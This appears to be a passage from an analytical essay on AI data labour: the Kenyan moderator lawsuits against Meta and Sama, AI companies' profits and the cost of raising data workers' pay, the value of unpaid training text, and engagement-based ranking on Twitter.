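In Nairobi, Sama recruited, paid and dismissed the moderators. Meta wrote the content rules, supplied the software and set the performance and accuracy measures. A moderator who wanted more time per video could only ask Sama, and if Sama agreed, it risked missing Meta's targets.

In most legal systems the duty to provide a safe workplace falls mainly on the employer. Companies that outsource content moderation have sensible grounds for leaving this duty to the contractor. Nobody expects a bank to manage sick leave for the cooks its catering firm employs, and a specialist employer in Nairobi should know Kenyan labour law better than a company in California. But a bank doesn't give the cooks its own software or time each dish they make, and the comparison weakens as a client takes more control over how people work.

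Meta defends its outsourcing by saying that it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard in their markets and provide on-site support from trained practitioners. That is a reasonable policy, but it also shows that Meta can dictate working conditions when it chooses to. Margarida Silva of SOMO told Arends that the technology companies create the conditions of the work and could use that power to improve them. Courts should be careful about treating welfare clauses in a contract as proof that the lead firm is the employer, because lead firms would then have a reason to leave them out. Control over pace and tools is a better test, because a lead firm can't give it up without giving up much of what it is paying for.

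### Daniel Motaung's suit

Daniel Motaung, a South African, moderated Facebook posts for Sama and in 2019 led an attempt to form a union there. Sama dismissed him. According to Vota's *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (2026), TIME reported that Sama accused him in the dismissal letter of putting its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

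In May 2022 Motaung sued Sama and two Meta companies, one American and one Irish. He alleged union-busting, irregular pay, poor mental health support and violations of privacy and dignity. He also alleged forced labour and human trafficking, saying Sama used misleading job advertisements to bring people to Nairobi without warning them what the work was. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a charity that tracks complaints against companies. If Motaung is right about the advertisements, the second step of the defence from mutual benefit fails for these workers, because they didn't knowingly accept the job.

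Before considering any of this, the court had to decide whether Meta could be a defendant. Meta argued that it was incorporated in the United States and Ireland and did no business in Kenya. Motaung answered that Meta offered its products to Kenyans and earned advertising revenue there. He added that his work was directly related to the survival and improvement of Facebook (Employment and Labour Relations Court of Kenya, 2023). In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case. Meta challenged this, and Gakeri did not give Motaung permission to serve the papers abroad until January 2024. Nothias (2026), a New York University scholar who has summarised the Kenyan suits, thinks delay was one of Meta's main aims.

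### The mass dismissal

In January 2023 Sama announced that it was leaving content moderation for economic reasons and would cut about 200 jobs. The contract passed to Majorel. Forty-three moderators sued, and by June the group had grown to 184. They argued that the redundancies were a sham because a different firm was now doing the same work. They also alleged that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama, which would amount to a blacklist.

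The moderators did well in court at first. In March 2023 Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi temporarily stopped the dismissals. In June another judge, Byram Ongaya, called Meta the moderators' principal employer, partly because they used Meta's software and worked to its measures of performance and accuracy. Ongaya ordered Meta to provide proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care.

The orders had little practical effect. Meta agreed to mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice, but the talks collapsed in October. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, accused the companies of stalling by repeatedly requesting extensions. DW reported that the moderators had rejected an offer as too low. The moderators said the companies hadn't paid their wages while the order was in force, and asked the court to hold Meta in contempt. In December 2023 Nderi declined, finding that Meta had not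 "deliberately and contemptuously" disobeyed.

In May 2023, during these proceedings, more than 150 people who had worked on content for Meta, ByteDance (TikTok's owner) and OpenAI formed the African Content Moderators Union, with help from the Communications Workers' Union of Kenya. Organising across several companies seems wise in an industry where a contract can move in a month, since a union confined to Sama's Facebook team would have lost its workplace before it could negotiate. The union has also helped research the supply chains its members work in. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, one of its maps traces data and knowledge from 39 African countries through subcontractors, mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung.

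### What the appeal judges decided

On 20 September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal (2024) dismissed Meta's two appeals, one in each case, as "devoid of merit". The judges found that the employment court could properly intervene when the moderators faced dismissal, so both cases could go to trial in Kenya with Meta as a defendant. This was a significant win for the moderators, but it concerned jurisdiction, and the judges did not find that Meta had harmed anyone or owed anyone money.

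In a separate decision, the appeal judges ruled against the moderators and set aside Ongaya's orders on working conditions, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*. The "true employer" ruling was an interim finding, and the trial court will have to decide the question on full evidence, though campaigners still cite the ruling as settled.

Meta then planned to appeal to the Supreme Court and asked Nderi to pause the dismissal case in the meantime. Nation.Africa's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* reports that Nderi refused, calling the application "misconceived".

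Reports of a further appeal ruling in 2026 appear to be mistaken. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya's AI Hub* (2026) says that the Court of Appeal ruled against Meta a few weeks before 16 April 2026, but the phrase it quotes, "devoid of merit", comes from the 2024 judgment. Nothias's history of the cases, presented in late March 2026, includes no later appeal ruling.

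Press accounts also give conflicting figures for the moderators' claim. Several, including the Associated Press, put it at $1.6 billion, but Nothias and a 2023 DW report attach that figure to a different suit against Meta, over violence in Ethiopia. Nation.Africa puts the moderators' claim at 25.9 billion shillings, roughly $200 million, or a little over $1 million for each of 186 people.

The two moderator cases, now consolidated, are still some way from judgment. In April 2026 the court ordered witnesses for Meta and Sama to appear for cross-examination, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). They include Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, who said in a sworn statement that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The moderators say both claims are misleading.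 The order is the most useful step so far on the question of responsibility, because documents and witnesses can establish how much control Meta had. The court also refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition, nearly four years after he first sued.

### The end of Sama

Leila Janah founded Samasource, as Sama was then called, in 2008 as a non-profit that would reduce poverty by giving digital work to poor people. Its donors included the Rockefeller Foundation, which gave about $1.6 million to its Kenyan programme between 2009 and 2015. Samasource began labelling data for Meta in 2017. In 2019 it became a for-profit company, with the old non-profit as a shareholder, and began moderating Facebook content.

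Vota reports a randomised study, unusual for this industry, in which the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar followed 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Those who received training and a referral to Sama's delivery centre later earned 37 per cent more a month than the comparison group, and their unemployment rate was ten percentage points lower. Those who received only the training had no measurable gains after two and a half years. The benefit apparently came from access to the job, which paid about two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage, including benefits. The study measured earnings and employment, so it can't show whether moderation was worth the psychological risk, but it is strong evidence that losing Sama's jobs would hurt workers.

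On 16 April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi, mostly among people who trained AI systems, because Meta had ended a major contract. Sama had tried to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Two months earlier the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet had revealed that workers were seeing intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. Grace told Arends that Meta emptied the work queues around midnight on the day the story appeared, and that managers then looked for the people who had talked. A Kenyan workers' organisation alleged retaliation, while Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards. The public learned of the privacy problem only because workers disclosed private footage, although Meta may have had a genuine complaint about the disclosure. Workers lost their jobs whether or not they had spoken.

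More claims followed. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that thirty former moderators sued Meta and Sama over trauma and exploitation, seeking 3.6 billion shillings, or about $900,000 each. In November, Sama wrote to its creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets, according to Perrigo (2026), who saw the letter and reported on it in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*.

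Sama's claim that litigation caused its failure deserves some scepticism. No Kenyan court is known to have ordered it to compensate the moderators. The suits must have brought legal fees and taken up management time, and may have deterred clients and lenders, but Sama had also lost its biggest customer seven months earlier. Blaming the suits puts the responsibility on former employees, when much of it may lie in the company's heavy reliance on one buyer.

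The liquidation makes Meta's liability much more important to the claimants. People who win damages from an insolvent company compete with its other creditors for whatever is left. If Sama was the only employer, the claimants could win every claim and still collect very little.

### The government and the outsourcing jobs

Kenya's government wants more of this work. Officials celebrated a $10 million pledge from ADEC Innovations, a Philippines-based outsourcing company, that came with 2,000 new jobs. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took its legal dispute to the President. According to a group of technology workers, the President said publicly in December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits.

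Thirty-five workers from content moderation, ride-hailing and other sectors petitioned a court to stop a bill that they believed favoured investors over workers' rights. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they also say the parliamentary majority leader confirmed that technology companies had threatened to leave Kenya unless the bill passed. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the government has in effect taken Meta's side.

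The government has reason for concern, since the randomised study suggests that these are better jobs than most applicants would otherwise find. But its sympathy didn't keep the jobs, and Meta ended the contract 16 months after the President's speech, with neither moderator case decided. Weakening labour law to attract a client doesn't guarantee that the client will stay. The Oversight Lab, which supports the workers' petition, compares relying on outsourcing to "building a house on sand" (HapaKenya, 2026). *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November the Lab called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

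### Has liability begun to work?

The jurisdiction rulings give some grounds for optimism. Since 2023, a lead firm can no longer assume that buying through a supplier keeps it out of Kenyan courts, and its lawyers will presumably price that risk into new contracts. But more than four years of litigation have produced no trial judgment and no damages. The interim orders on pay and medical care went largely unenforced, and the appeal judges then set some of them aside.

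Pessimists think that work moves away when workers claim their rights. Equidem's *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* similarly accuses Meta of cutting contractual ties to evade accountability. The order of events is consistent with this accusation. Motaung sued in 2022, and Sama gave up moderation the next year. The court allowed the cases to proceed, and the remaining Meta contract ended.

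However, the order of events is weak evidence that the lawsuits caused Meta to leave Sama. Meta kept more than a thousand people working there for three years after the mass dismissal case began, while the two companies were co-defendants. The leak about the smart glasses better explains the timing in 2026. Meta has also been replacing some human review with software and moving work to cheaper suppliers, so it would probably have cut some of these jobs anyway. The lawsuits may still have made it easier for Meta to drop Sama.

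Both readings could be partly right, because they depend on where liability applies. Suppose a lead firm expects claims to add $1 an hour to the cost of moderation in Kenya and nothing in a country with weaker courts. Moving the work then saves $1 an hour, and stronger rights in Kenya make moving more attractive. If the firm would face the same claims wherever it bought the work, moving would not reduce that cost, though the firm could still replace people with software.

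### Ghana, Europe and the United States

Meta's moderation work moved to places including Accra, where Majorel employed around 150 moderators by 2025. Similar complaints followed. The Guardian reported in April 2025 that lawyers from a Ghanaian firm and from Foxglove, the British group that supports the Kenyan claimants, were preparing claims over psychological injury and the dismissal of a moderator who had attempted suicide. Teleperformance, Majorel's French owner, disputed the allegations. Moving the work evidently did not prevent legal action, although claimants had to start again in a new legal system.

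Wealthy countries have offered moderators more, though less than one might expect. In the United States, Selena Scola, who moderated for Facebook through a contractor, sued the company in 2018. Her lawyers argued that Facebook had kept control over the work and used that control negligently, which avoided the question of who employed her. Facebook settled in 2020 for $52 million without admitting fault. The settlement covered about 11,250 moderators, an average of roughly $4,600 each before legal fees, with larger sums for people with a diagnosis. Facebook also agreed to provide counselling and tools such as muted sound. Because the case settled, it produced no judgment for others to rely on.

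In Ireland, moderators have been suing Facebook and its contractors in the High Court since 2019. A Barcelona court ruled in January 2024 that a moderator's psychological illness was work-related, which entitled the worker to better social security benefits. In 2025 Telus, whose local subsidiary moderated for Meta in Barcelona, laid off about 2,000 people when Meta ended the contract. Spanish labour law strengthened the workers' position in negotiating redundancy terms, but it could not make Meta renew the contract.

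Due diligence laws come closer to making the buyer liable. They require large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains and act on what they find. France's 2017 law requires the country's largest companies to publish and carry out a vigilance plan, and people harmed by a failure to do so can sue for damages. The law covers Teleperformance, including its subsidiaries' work in Ghana and Colombia, but not Meta, because it applies only to companies established in France.

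The EU's due diligence directive would cover Meta, since it applies to foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion of annual turnover in the EU. Moderation is a service that Meta buys to run its own product, so it should count as part of the supply chain. However, EU lawmakers agreed in December 2025 to narrow the directive. It will not apply until 2029, and they dropped the common European rule that would have let victims sue, leaving that to each member state. Regulators will be able to fine a company that ignores dangerous conditions at a supplier, but the fine may go to a European treasury, and a moderator in Nairobi or Accra may still depend on a local lawsuit for compensation.

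## Who receives the gains and whether they depend on low pay

Courts and regulators may eventually make lead firms pay more for data work. How much this would hurt the firms depends on what they earn and how much of it comes from paying data workers little. The clearest winner from AI so far is a chip designer, and some of the biggest buyers of data work have made little or no profit, although Estrada's paper refers to "astronomical profits" across the industry.

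### Revenue, profit, market value and benefit to users

Revenue is the money a company takes from its customers. Operating profit is what remains after the costs of running the business, and net profit also counts taxes, interest and gains or losses on investments. Market value is the total price of the company's shares, so it depends mostly on what investors expect the company to earn later. Users benefit when a product is worth more to them than it costs. Someone who would pay $50 a month for a chatbot and gets it for $20 is $30 a month better off, but no accounts record that gain.

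A company can have a high market value while making an operating loss. In *Anthropic*, a note for the data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) discussed what the maker of the Claude chatbot would have to show to justify a market value of $965 billion. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion by the end of its first day of trading in November, according to an Associated Press report, although it had just reported an operating loss.

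Users can also gain at a company's expense. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, money that its customers kept. If cheap data work helps make cheap chatbots possible, some of the gain from low pay goes to users.

### Which companies profit from AI

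Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, or 56 cents for every dollar of revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet, which earns money from advertising and renting out computers, reported higher third-quarter revenue but lower net income, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Anthropic sells access to its models.

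| Company, latest quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | $65.3 billion |
| Alphabet | $127.6 billion | $40.6 billion | $26.5 billion |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −$23.3 billion |

Only part of Alphabet's profit comes from AI, since search advertising and its other consumer services still bring in three-quarters of its revenue. The clearest AI profit is in its cloud business, where demand for AI helped raise operating profit from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion in a year.

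Anthropic's net loss is misleading because most of it is an accounting adjustment that took no money out of the company. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that the adjustment accounted for $94 billion of a $104 billion net loss over nine months. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, a form of debt that lenders can exchange for shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

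The operating loss of $567 million is more informative, though the business was probably close to breaking even. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity it had bought at short notice. It had also recorded a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. AP calls profit "still elusive" for Anthropic and its rivals, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a newsletter analysis of the share prospectus, argues that the company is profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

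OpenAI seems further from profit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, its adjusted gross margin in 2025 was 33 per cent, so it spent about two-thirds of its revenue on delivering its services before it paid for training new models. It does not plan to take in more cash than it spends until 2030.

Much of the money these developers lose becomes revenue for the companies that sell them computing. Anthropic alone has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A developer that saves money on labelling can spend it on chips, so low pay for data workers may enrich shareholders in companies that never hired those workers.

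Some suppliers of data work also make money. Surge AI, which recruits annotators for chatbot companies, has been profitable since it started, and its founder reportedly still owns about three-quarters of it. *The invisible labor of AI*, The Verge's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, describes Mercor and its rival Handshake as "arguably the only businesses making real money from AI". Nvidia's results show that this is wrong, though it is closer to the truth for companies that work directly on training models.

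### What companies spend on human data

In the AI industry, "human data" means the examples, ratings and tests that people produce for training models. The term covers annotation but not content moderation. In *Feeding the machine*, an investigation for The Verge, Dzieza and Field (2025) put AI developers' spending on human data at over $10 billion in 2025. The figure comes from rough estimates by investors and industry insiders, who thought that about five companies accounted for the vast majority of the spending.

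An industry total of $10 billion is plausible, but one list of suppliers' revenues doesn't confirm it. In *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers*, Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, gives annual revenues of $1.5 billion for Scale AI, $1.2 billion for Surge, $1.1 billion for Handshake and $1 billion for Mercor. Three smaller suppliers bring the total to about $5.5 billion. The figures come from different dates and leave out outsourcing firms such as Sama and Telus, as well as annotators whom lead firms pay directly.

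AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, quotes a much higher estimate from Sean Cai of $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each lab, but says it is unclear what the figure covers. At that rate, five labs would spend $50 billion to $75 billion a year, at least nine times the combined revenue of Sacra's seven suppliers. Either the figure includes much more than payments to suppliers, or it is wrong.

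Whether human data is a large cost depends on the comparison. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang use the combined 2024 revenues of the main labelling companies to measure the cost of human data, and find that it was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training that year's leading models. They also cite a small model for writing database queries that used $360 of computing and 600 examples, and estimate that the examples cost about $60,000.

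However, their computing figure covers only final training runs. It leaves out earlier experiments and the cost of building data centres, while the labelling figure includes work for every client. OpenAI alone planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, more than three times what the whole industry was estimated to have spent on human data the year before.

### Whether the product needs the work

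Estrada's ambiguous word "enable" leaves room for at least three links between data work and profit:

- The product needs the work, so there would be nothing to sell without it.
- The profit needs the low pay, and would disappear if workers earned decent wages.
- Underpayment accounts for a large share of the profit, though some profit would remain without it.

There is strong evidence that AI products need data work. Mechanical Turk workers labelled the image collections that researchers used in the early 2010s to show that machine learning could work, and people's ratings of answers gave ChatGPT its conversational manner. Developers now also buy rubrics, detailed lists of criteria for grading a model's work. One rubric can take ten hours or more to write, and suppliers told Dzieza and Field that labs order tens or hundreds of thousands for a single training run. At ten hours each, 100,000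 rubrics would take 500 people a year of full-time work.

Developers are trying to reduce this dependence by training models on text that other models generate. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by someone who trains models for a living, points out that this text still derives from examples people wrote. Daniel Kang told Dzieza and Field that the need for human data should fall as models improve, if the labs are right about how far their systems will generalise. Spending on human data has risen so far.

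But a product can depend on workers who are not exploited. Chatbots also need electricians, and this is not evidence that electricians are underpaid.

### What doubling pay would cost

If decent wages would wipe out the profits, a large pay rise should cost about as much as the companies earn. Dzieza and Field report $10 billion in supplier revenue. Suppliers have gross margins of 30 to 40 per cent, according to Sacra, so at most about 70 per cent of that revenue, or $7 billion, reaches workers. Doubling pay would then cost up to another $7 billion a year, assuming that lead firms cover the whole increase and buy the same number of hours, and that suppliers keep the same margin in dollars.

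The calculation estimates annual net profits by multiplying the latest quarterly figures by four, which gives $106 billion for Alphabet and $261 billion for Nvidia. Nvidia's profit has been rising quickly, while a loss on investments pulled Alphabet's down. The calculation leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, whose profits would make the cost look smaller.

| Estimate of yearly spending on human data | Cost of doubling pay | Share of Alphabet's profit | Share of Alphabet's and Nvidia's profits together |
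|---|---|---|---|
| $5.5 billion (revenue of seven suppliers) | $3.9 billion | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| $10 billion (Dzieza and Field) | $7 billion | 6.6% | 1.9% |
| $75 billion (highest estimate, for five labs) | $52.5 billion | 49.6% | 14.3% |

On the middle estimate, doubling the pay of everyone who produces human data would cost about 2 per cent of the two companies' profits. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the spending figure is for 2025 and the profits are for late 2026. If spending on human data has doubled since, the share would be nearly 4 per cent. The cost looks serious only on the highest estimate, which is hard to reconcile with what suppliers earn. The figures overstate the cost to Alphabet, which buys only part of the industry's data.

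Higher pay would cost little for the work that critics most often mention. Doubling the labellers' $2 an hour would have added about $32,000 to OpenAI's $200,000 contract with Sama. The $10 billion excludes content moderation, but raising pay there can also cost little. If the roughly 260 moderators in Nairobi worked 2,000 hours a year at $2 an hour, doubling their pay would cost about $1 million a year.

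It is less clear whether companies with thin profits depend on low pay. If Anthropic accounts for a fifth of the $10 billion, doubling pay would cost it up to $1.4 billion a year, or $350 million a quarter. That is 2 per cent of its third-quarter revenue, but more than a third of its second-quarter operating profit of $974 million. Low pay could therefore make the difference between a small profit and a small loss. Many other decisions could too, and the price cuts cost Anthropic more than doubling pay would have.

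### The suppliers' profits

Pay matters far more to suppliers. Suppose a supplier charges $100 for work, pays the workers $65 and keeps $35. A 10 per cent pay rise would cost it $6.50 and cut its margin by almost a fifth. If it doubled pay without raising its price, it would lose $30. A single supplier can't easily charge more, because every AI developer uses several suppliers and can quickly move its money elsewhere. If a law or a union agreement raised pay at every supplier, they could all raise their prices.

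Low pay can add even more to the owners' wealth on paper. Investors have valued these companies at about 30 times annual net revenue, according to Sacra. If net revenue means what is left after paying workers, as Mercor's figures suggest, a supplier that cuts its yearly pay bill by $1 adds about $30 to its market value. Mercor's three founders became billionaires at 22. Owners can also lose this wealth. The market value of the Australian supplier Appen fell by 97 per cent from the equivalent of $4.3 billion in 2020.

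Still, the lowest-paying suppliers don't seem to be the most successful. Surge paid annotators around $30 an hour, more than Scale did, and reportedly overtook it in 2024, with over $1 billion in revenue against Scale's $870 million. Workers are suing Surge over misclassification and unpaid wages, but its success is good evidence that a supplier can make money without paying the lowest rates.

### How much of the profit is underpayment

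How much of a company's profit comes from underpayment depends on what fair pay would be. If fair pay were double the present rate, underpayment would be worth $7 billion a year, again 2 per cent of Alphabet's and Nvidia's combined profits. Some estimates of buyers' power on Mechanical Turk imply that clients could hold pay to a fifth of what the work is worth. If the whole industry did so, fair pay would be five times the present rate, and underpayment would be worth $28 billion, or about 8 per cent of those profits.

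The Reboot essay goes much further, claiming that Mercor and Surge can advertise $50 an hour because labs would pay more than 100 times as much. This must refer to what labs would be willing to pay rather than what they do pay, because suppliers that charged 100 times their workers' pay would have gross margins of 99 per cent. The claim may be true of a few hours of work by exceptional mathematicians, but it cannot be true of data work in general, since 100 times the present pay would be $700 billion a year, nearly twice Alphabet's and Nvidia's annualised profits combined.

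Underpayment seems to account for a small share of the largest companies' profits, but probably a large share of some suppliers' profits. Critics who focus on famous, highly profitable companies may be looking in the wrong place for profits that depend on low pay, even if those companies have the most power to raise pay.

### Why necessary work can be cheap

An industry worth trillions could depend on work that costs it very little. Adam Smith noticed that water, which people cannot live without, is far cheaper than diamonds. The usual explanation is that a price reflects the value of a little more of something, and where water is plentiful, another litre is worth very little.

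Suppose a chatbot will bring in $1 billion and needs a million hours of labelling. Without any labelling there would be no chatbot, so in one sense each hour is worth $1,000. But if one annotator leaves, the company loses only that person's work and can hire someone else for $2 an hour, so the annotator has little power to ask for more. If all the annotators could refuse together, and nobody could replace them, they could ask for far more than $2.

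The fact that the chatbot couldn't exist without the workers doesn't mean they deserve $1,000 an hour. It couldn't exist without the engineers or the electricity company either. If everyone who was indispensable received the full value of the product, the company would have to pay out the same $1 billion several times over. Being necessary gives someone a reason to expect a share, but it doesn't determine how large that share should be.

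Chips are necessary too, and Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs because buyers have few good alternatives. The economist Alfred Marshall explained in the nineteenth century why suppliers of even a cheap input can have bargaining power. Plasterers' wages are a small part of the cost of a house, so builders would hardly build fewer houses if plasterers won a large pay rise. Data workers' wages are likewise a small part of the cost of AI, but data workers can't stop employers from hiring someone else.

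### What else companies get from low pay

Critics can reply that the wage bill understates what companies gain. Badly paid, insecure workers also give a company speed and flexibility, because it can hire thousands for a project and drop them afterwards. Scale once asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers in a single request. This speed and flexibility may be worth more than the savings on wages. If a better model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10 per cent, a month's delay in releasing it would cost the company about $570 million, nearly five times the monthly cost of doubling pay under the assumptions above.

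This argument is good on insecurity but weaker on low rates. Higher pay would normally attract people faster, so a company in a hurry has a reason to offer more. Its flexibility comes from the supply of people who wait without pay. If everyone who produces human data had the same share of unpaid hours as the platform workers in the study AlgorithmWatch quotes, paying for those hours at the same rate would add 52 per cent to their pay, or about $3.7 billion a year. This would still be small beside the largest companies' profits.

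Anthropic pays much more for computing capacity bought at short notice than for capacity under multi-year contracts, because sellers want compensation for the uncertainty. Annotators who stay available without guaranteed hours bear a similar uncertainty, but they often earn less than people with steady jobs.

Companies also benefit when workers can't bargain. If Marshall was right, organised data workers could win large rises without much reducing the demand for labelling, so keeping them unorganised may save lead firms far more than $7 billion a year. This is speculative because nobody has seen data workers bargain across the whole industry. When some American raters won a rise, Google ended the supplier's contract the following year.

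Because the wage bill is small, Alphabet cannot plausibly claim that paying more would put it out of business, and Anthropic, with $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, would struggle to make that claim. The two criticisms of the industry are therefore in tension, because the less its profits depend on low pay, the easier it would be to raise pay and the worse it looks if it doesn't.

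A defender can answer that being able to pay more doesn't create a duty to do so, just as a billionaire doesn't owe a barber twice the normal price of a haircut. This is a fair reply to critics who think pay should rise with the buyer's wealth, but most critics believe the present rate is already unfair. A better defence is that raising pay only in Kenya could move the work elsewhere, even if worldwide demand for labelling barely fell.

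### The value of unpaid writing

Most of the people who wrote the web pages, books and code used to train language models have received nothing from the developers. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) tries to estimate what paying them would cost, based on a study of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024.

They followed earlier estimates of each model's training cost, which add up the cost of hardware, electricity and, for some models, researchers' salaries. They then estimated the text's replacement cost, meaning the cost of producing an equally useful dataset from scratch. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At 1,800 words an hour, a thousand words cost about $2.14 and a trillion words cost about $2.1 billion.

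Kandpal and Raffel chose these assumptions to keep the estimate low. Under them, a 70,000-word novel would cost $150 to write and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* about $86,000, though the encyclopaedia's fifteenth edition actually cost $32 million before printing. They note that their own paper would have taken two hours to write at the assumed speed, and say in a footnote that it took considerably longer.

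Even so, they estimate that writing the training text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. For GPT-4, the ratio is about 300. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, they give a ratio of 6,000, well above their headline range. The ratio is a poor measure of how much a company owes, because a developer that trained the same model on the same text with cheaper chips would have a higher ratio without taking more from writers.

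Kandpal and Raffel value the training text for many recent models at over $10 billion per model. They compared this cost with the yearly revenue of ten developers. It was more than a tenth of revenue for eight of them, including three for which it exceeded revenue.

If the companies owed these sums, AI would depend much more on unpaid writing than on low-paid data work. One $10 billion dataset would cost a single developer more than the whole industry would spend to double data workers' pay for a year. The companies save a large amount whether or not web writers count as workers.

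### Whether developers owe writers the replacement cost

The first difficulty is that Kandpal and Raffel define replacement cost as the cost of an equally useful dataset but estimate the cost of one with the same number of words. A developer that had to pay by the word would buy less text, choose it more carefully and train on it more than once. Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which training on the same text four times caused little loss of quality. On that basis a developer might need only a quarter as many words, which would cut a $10 billion bill to $2.5 billion. But better text would cost more per word, as the encyclopaedia shows, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

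Many developers train on the same web pages, and one company's use of a page doesn't stop another from using it. If ten developers each paid the full replacement cost, the writers would receive ten times the cost of their work. If the developers split one payment equally, each would pay a tenth of that cost.

Replacement cost also measures what the developer saved, which can be very different from what the writer lost or deserves. A neighbour's wall may shelter a garden and save its owner the price of building one, but the owner doesn't owe the neighbour that price. Kandpal and Raffel discuss a similar objection, in which a software engineer reads a blog post on a programming language, uses it to speed up a company's product and wins a promotion. Few people would say the engineer owes the blogger part of the raise.

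The comparison with the engineer has limits, because a developer copies billions of pages and sells a product that may take readers or commissions away from the people who wrote them. Sheltering a garden does not damage the neighbour's wall, but a journalist may lose income when people ask a chatbot instead of reading the article. This is a reason to compensate writers for harm. The harm is probably close to zero for an old forum post and large for some professional writing, a difference that a flat rate per word would not reflect.

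Replacement cost is better treated as an upper limit on a negotiated price. No developer would pay more for a text than it would cost to commission a substitute, or more than the text was worth to its business. The lower limit is what the writer would lose by letting the developer use the text. Publishers such as The Atlantic and Vox Media have signed licensing deals with OpenAI, so some text does have a market price between these limits. An individual blogger is unlikely to get such a deal, because the model would be almost as good without the blog. Writers, like annotators, might therefore do better by bargaining together.

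Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties as an alternative to payment in advance. A 5 per cent royalty on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been $850 million, while a developer with few customers would have paid very little. Royalties would ease the worry that only the richest companies could afford to train models, but someone would still have to decide who receives the money. Most web pages carry no machine-readable record of their author, and measuring how much each text contributed would in principle require retraining the model without it.

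## Commercial incentives as a cause of harm to users

Estrada also claims that the worst ethical failures in AI usually have a financial motive. Most products that companies sell have a commercial objective, meaning a business measure, such as clicks or cost, that engineers build an algorithm to raise or lower. It therefore proves little to point out that a harmful product made money, since harmless products make money too. The critic has to show how the incentive led to the harm. There are at least three routes:

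- An algorithm optimises a business measure that differs from what is good for the people it affects.
- A company saves money on the people who check the algorithm's output, so harmful output stays up.
- A company buys hurried or badly paid annotation, and its model learns from poor labels.

Colón Vargas (2024), in *Exploiting the Margin*, claims much more broadly that biased AI "serves capitalist ends in several ways". In this account, people with little power lose time correcting its mistakes, which helps to keep them powerless, and governments buy surveillance tools from companies. Both may be true, but neither would show that commercial incentives cause the bias, since someone can benefit from a harm without causing it.

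### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies sell advertisements, so they earn more when people stay longer. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by predicting whether the user would engage with them in any of ten ways, such as replying or lingering for at least two minutes. If people linger on posts that make them angry, this kind of ranking will show them more of those posts, even if nobody at the company wants to make users angry.

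Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, checked whether Twitter's ranking did this. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets the site would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed in random order. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of users' choices about whom to follow.

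| What participants reported | Engagement ranking compared with newest first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
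| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

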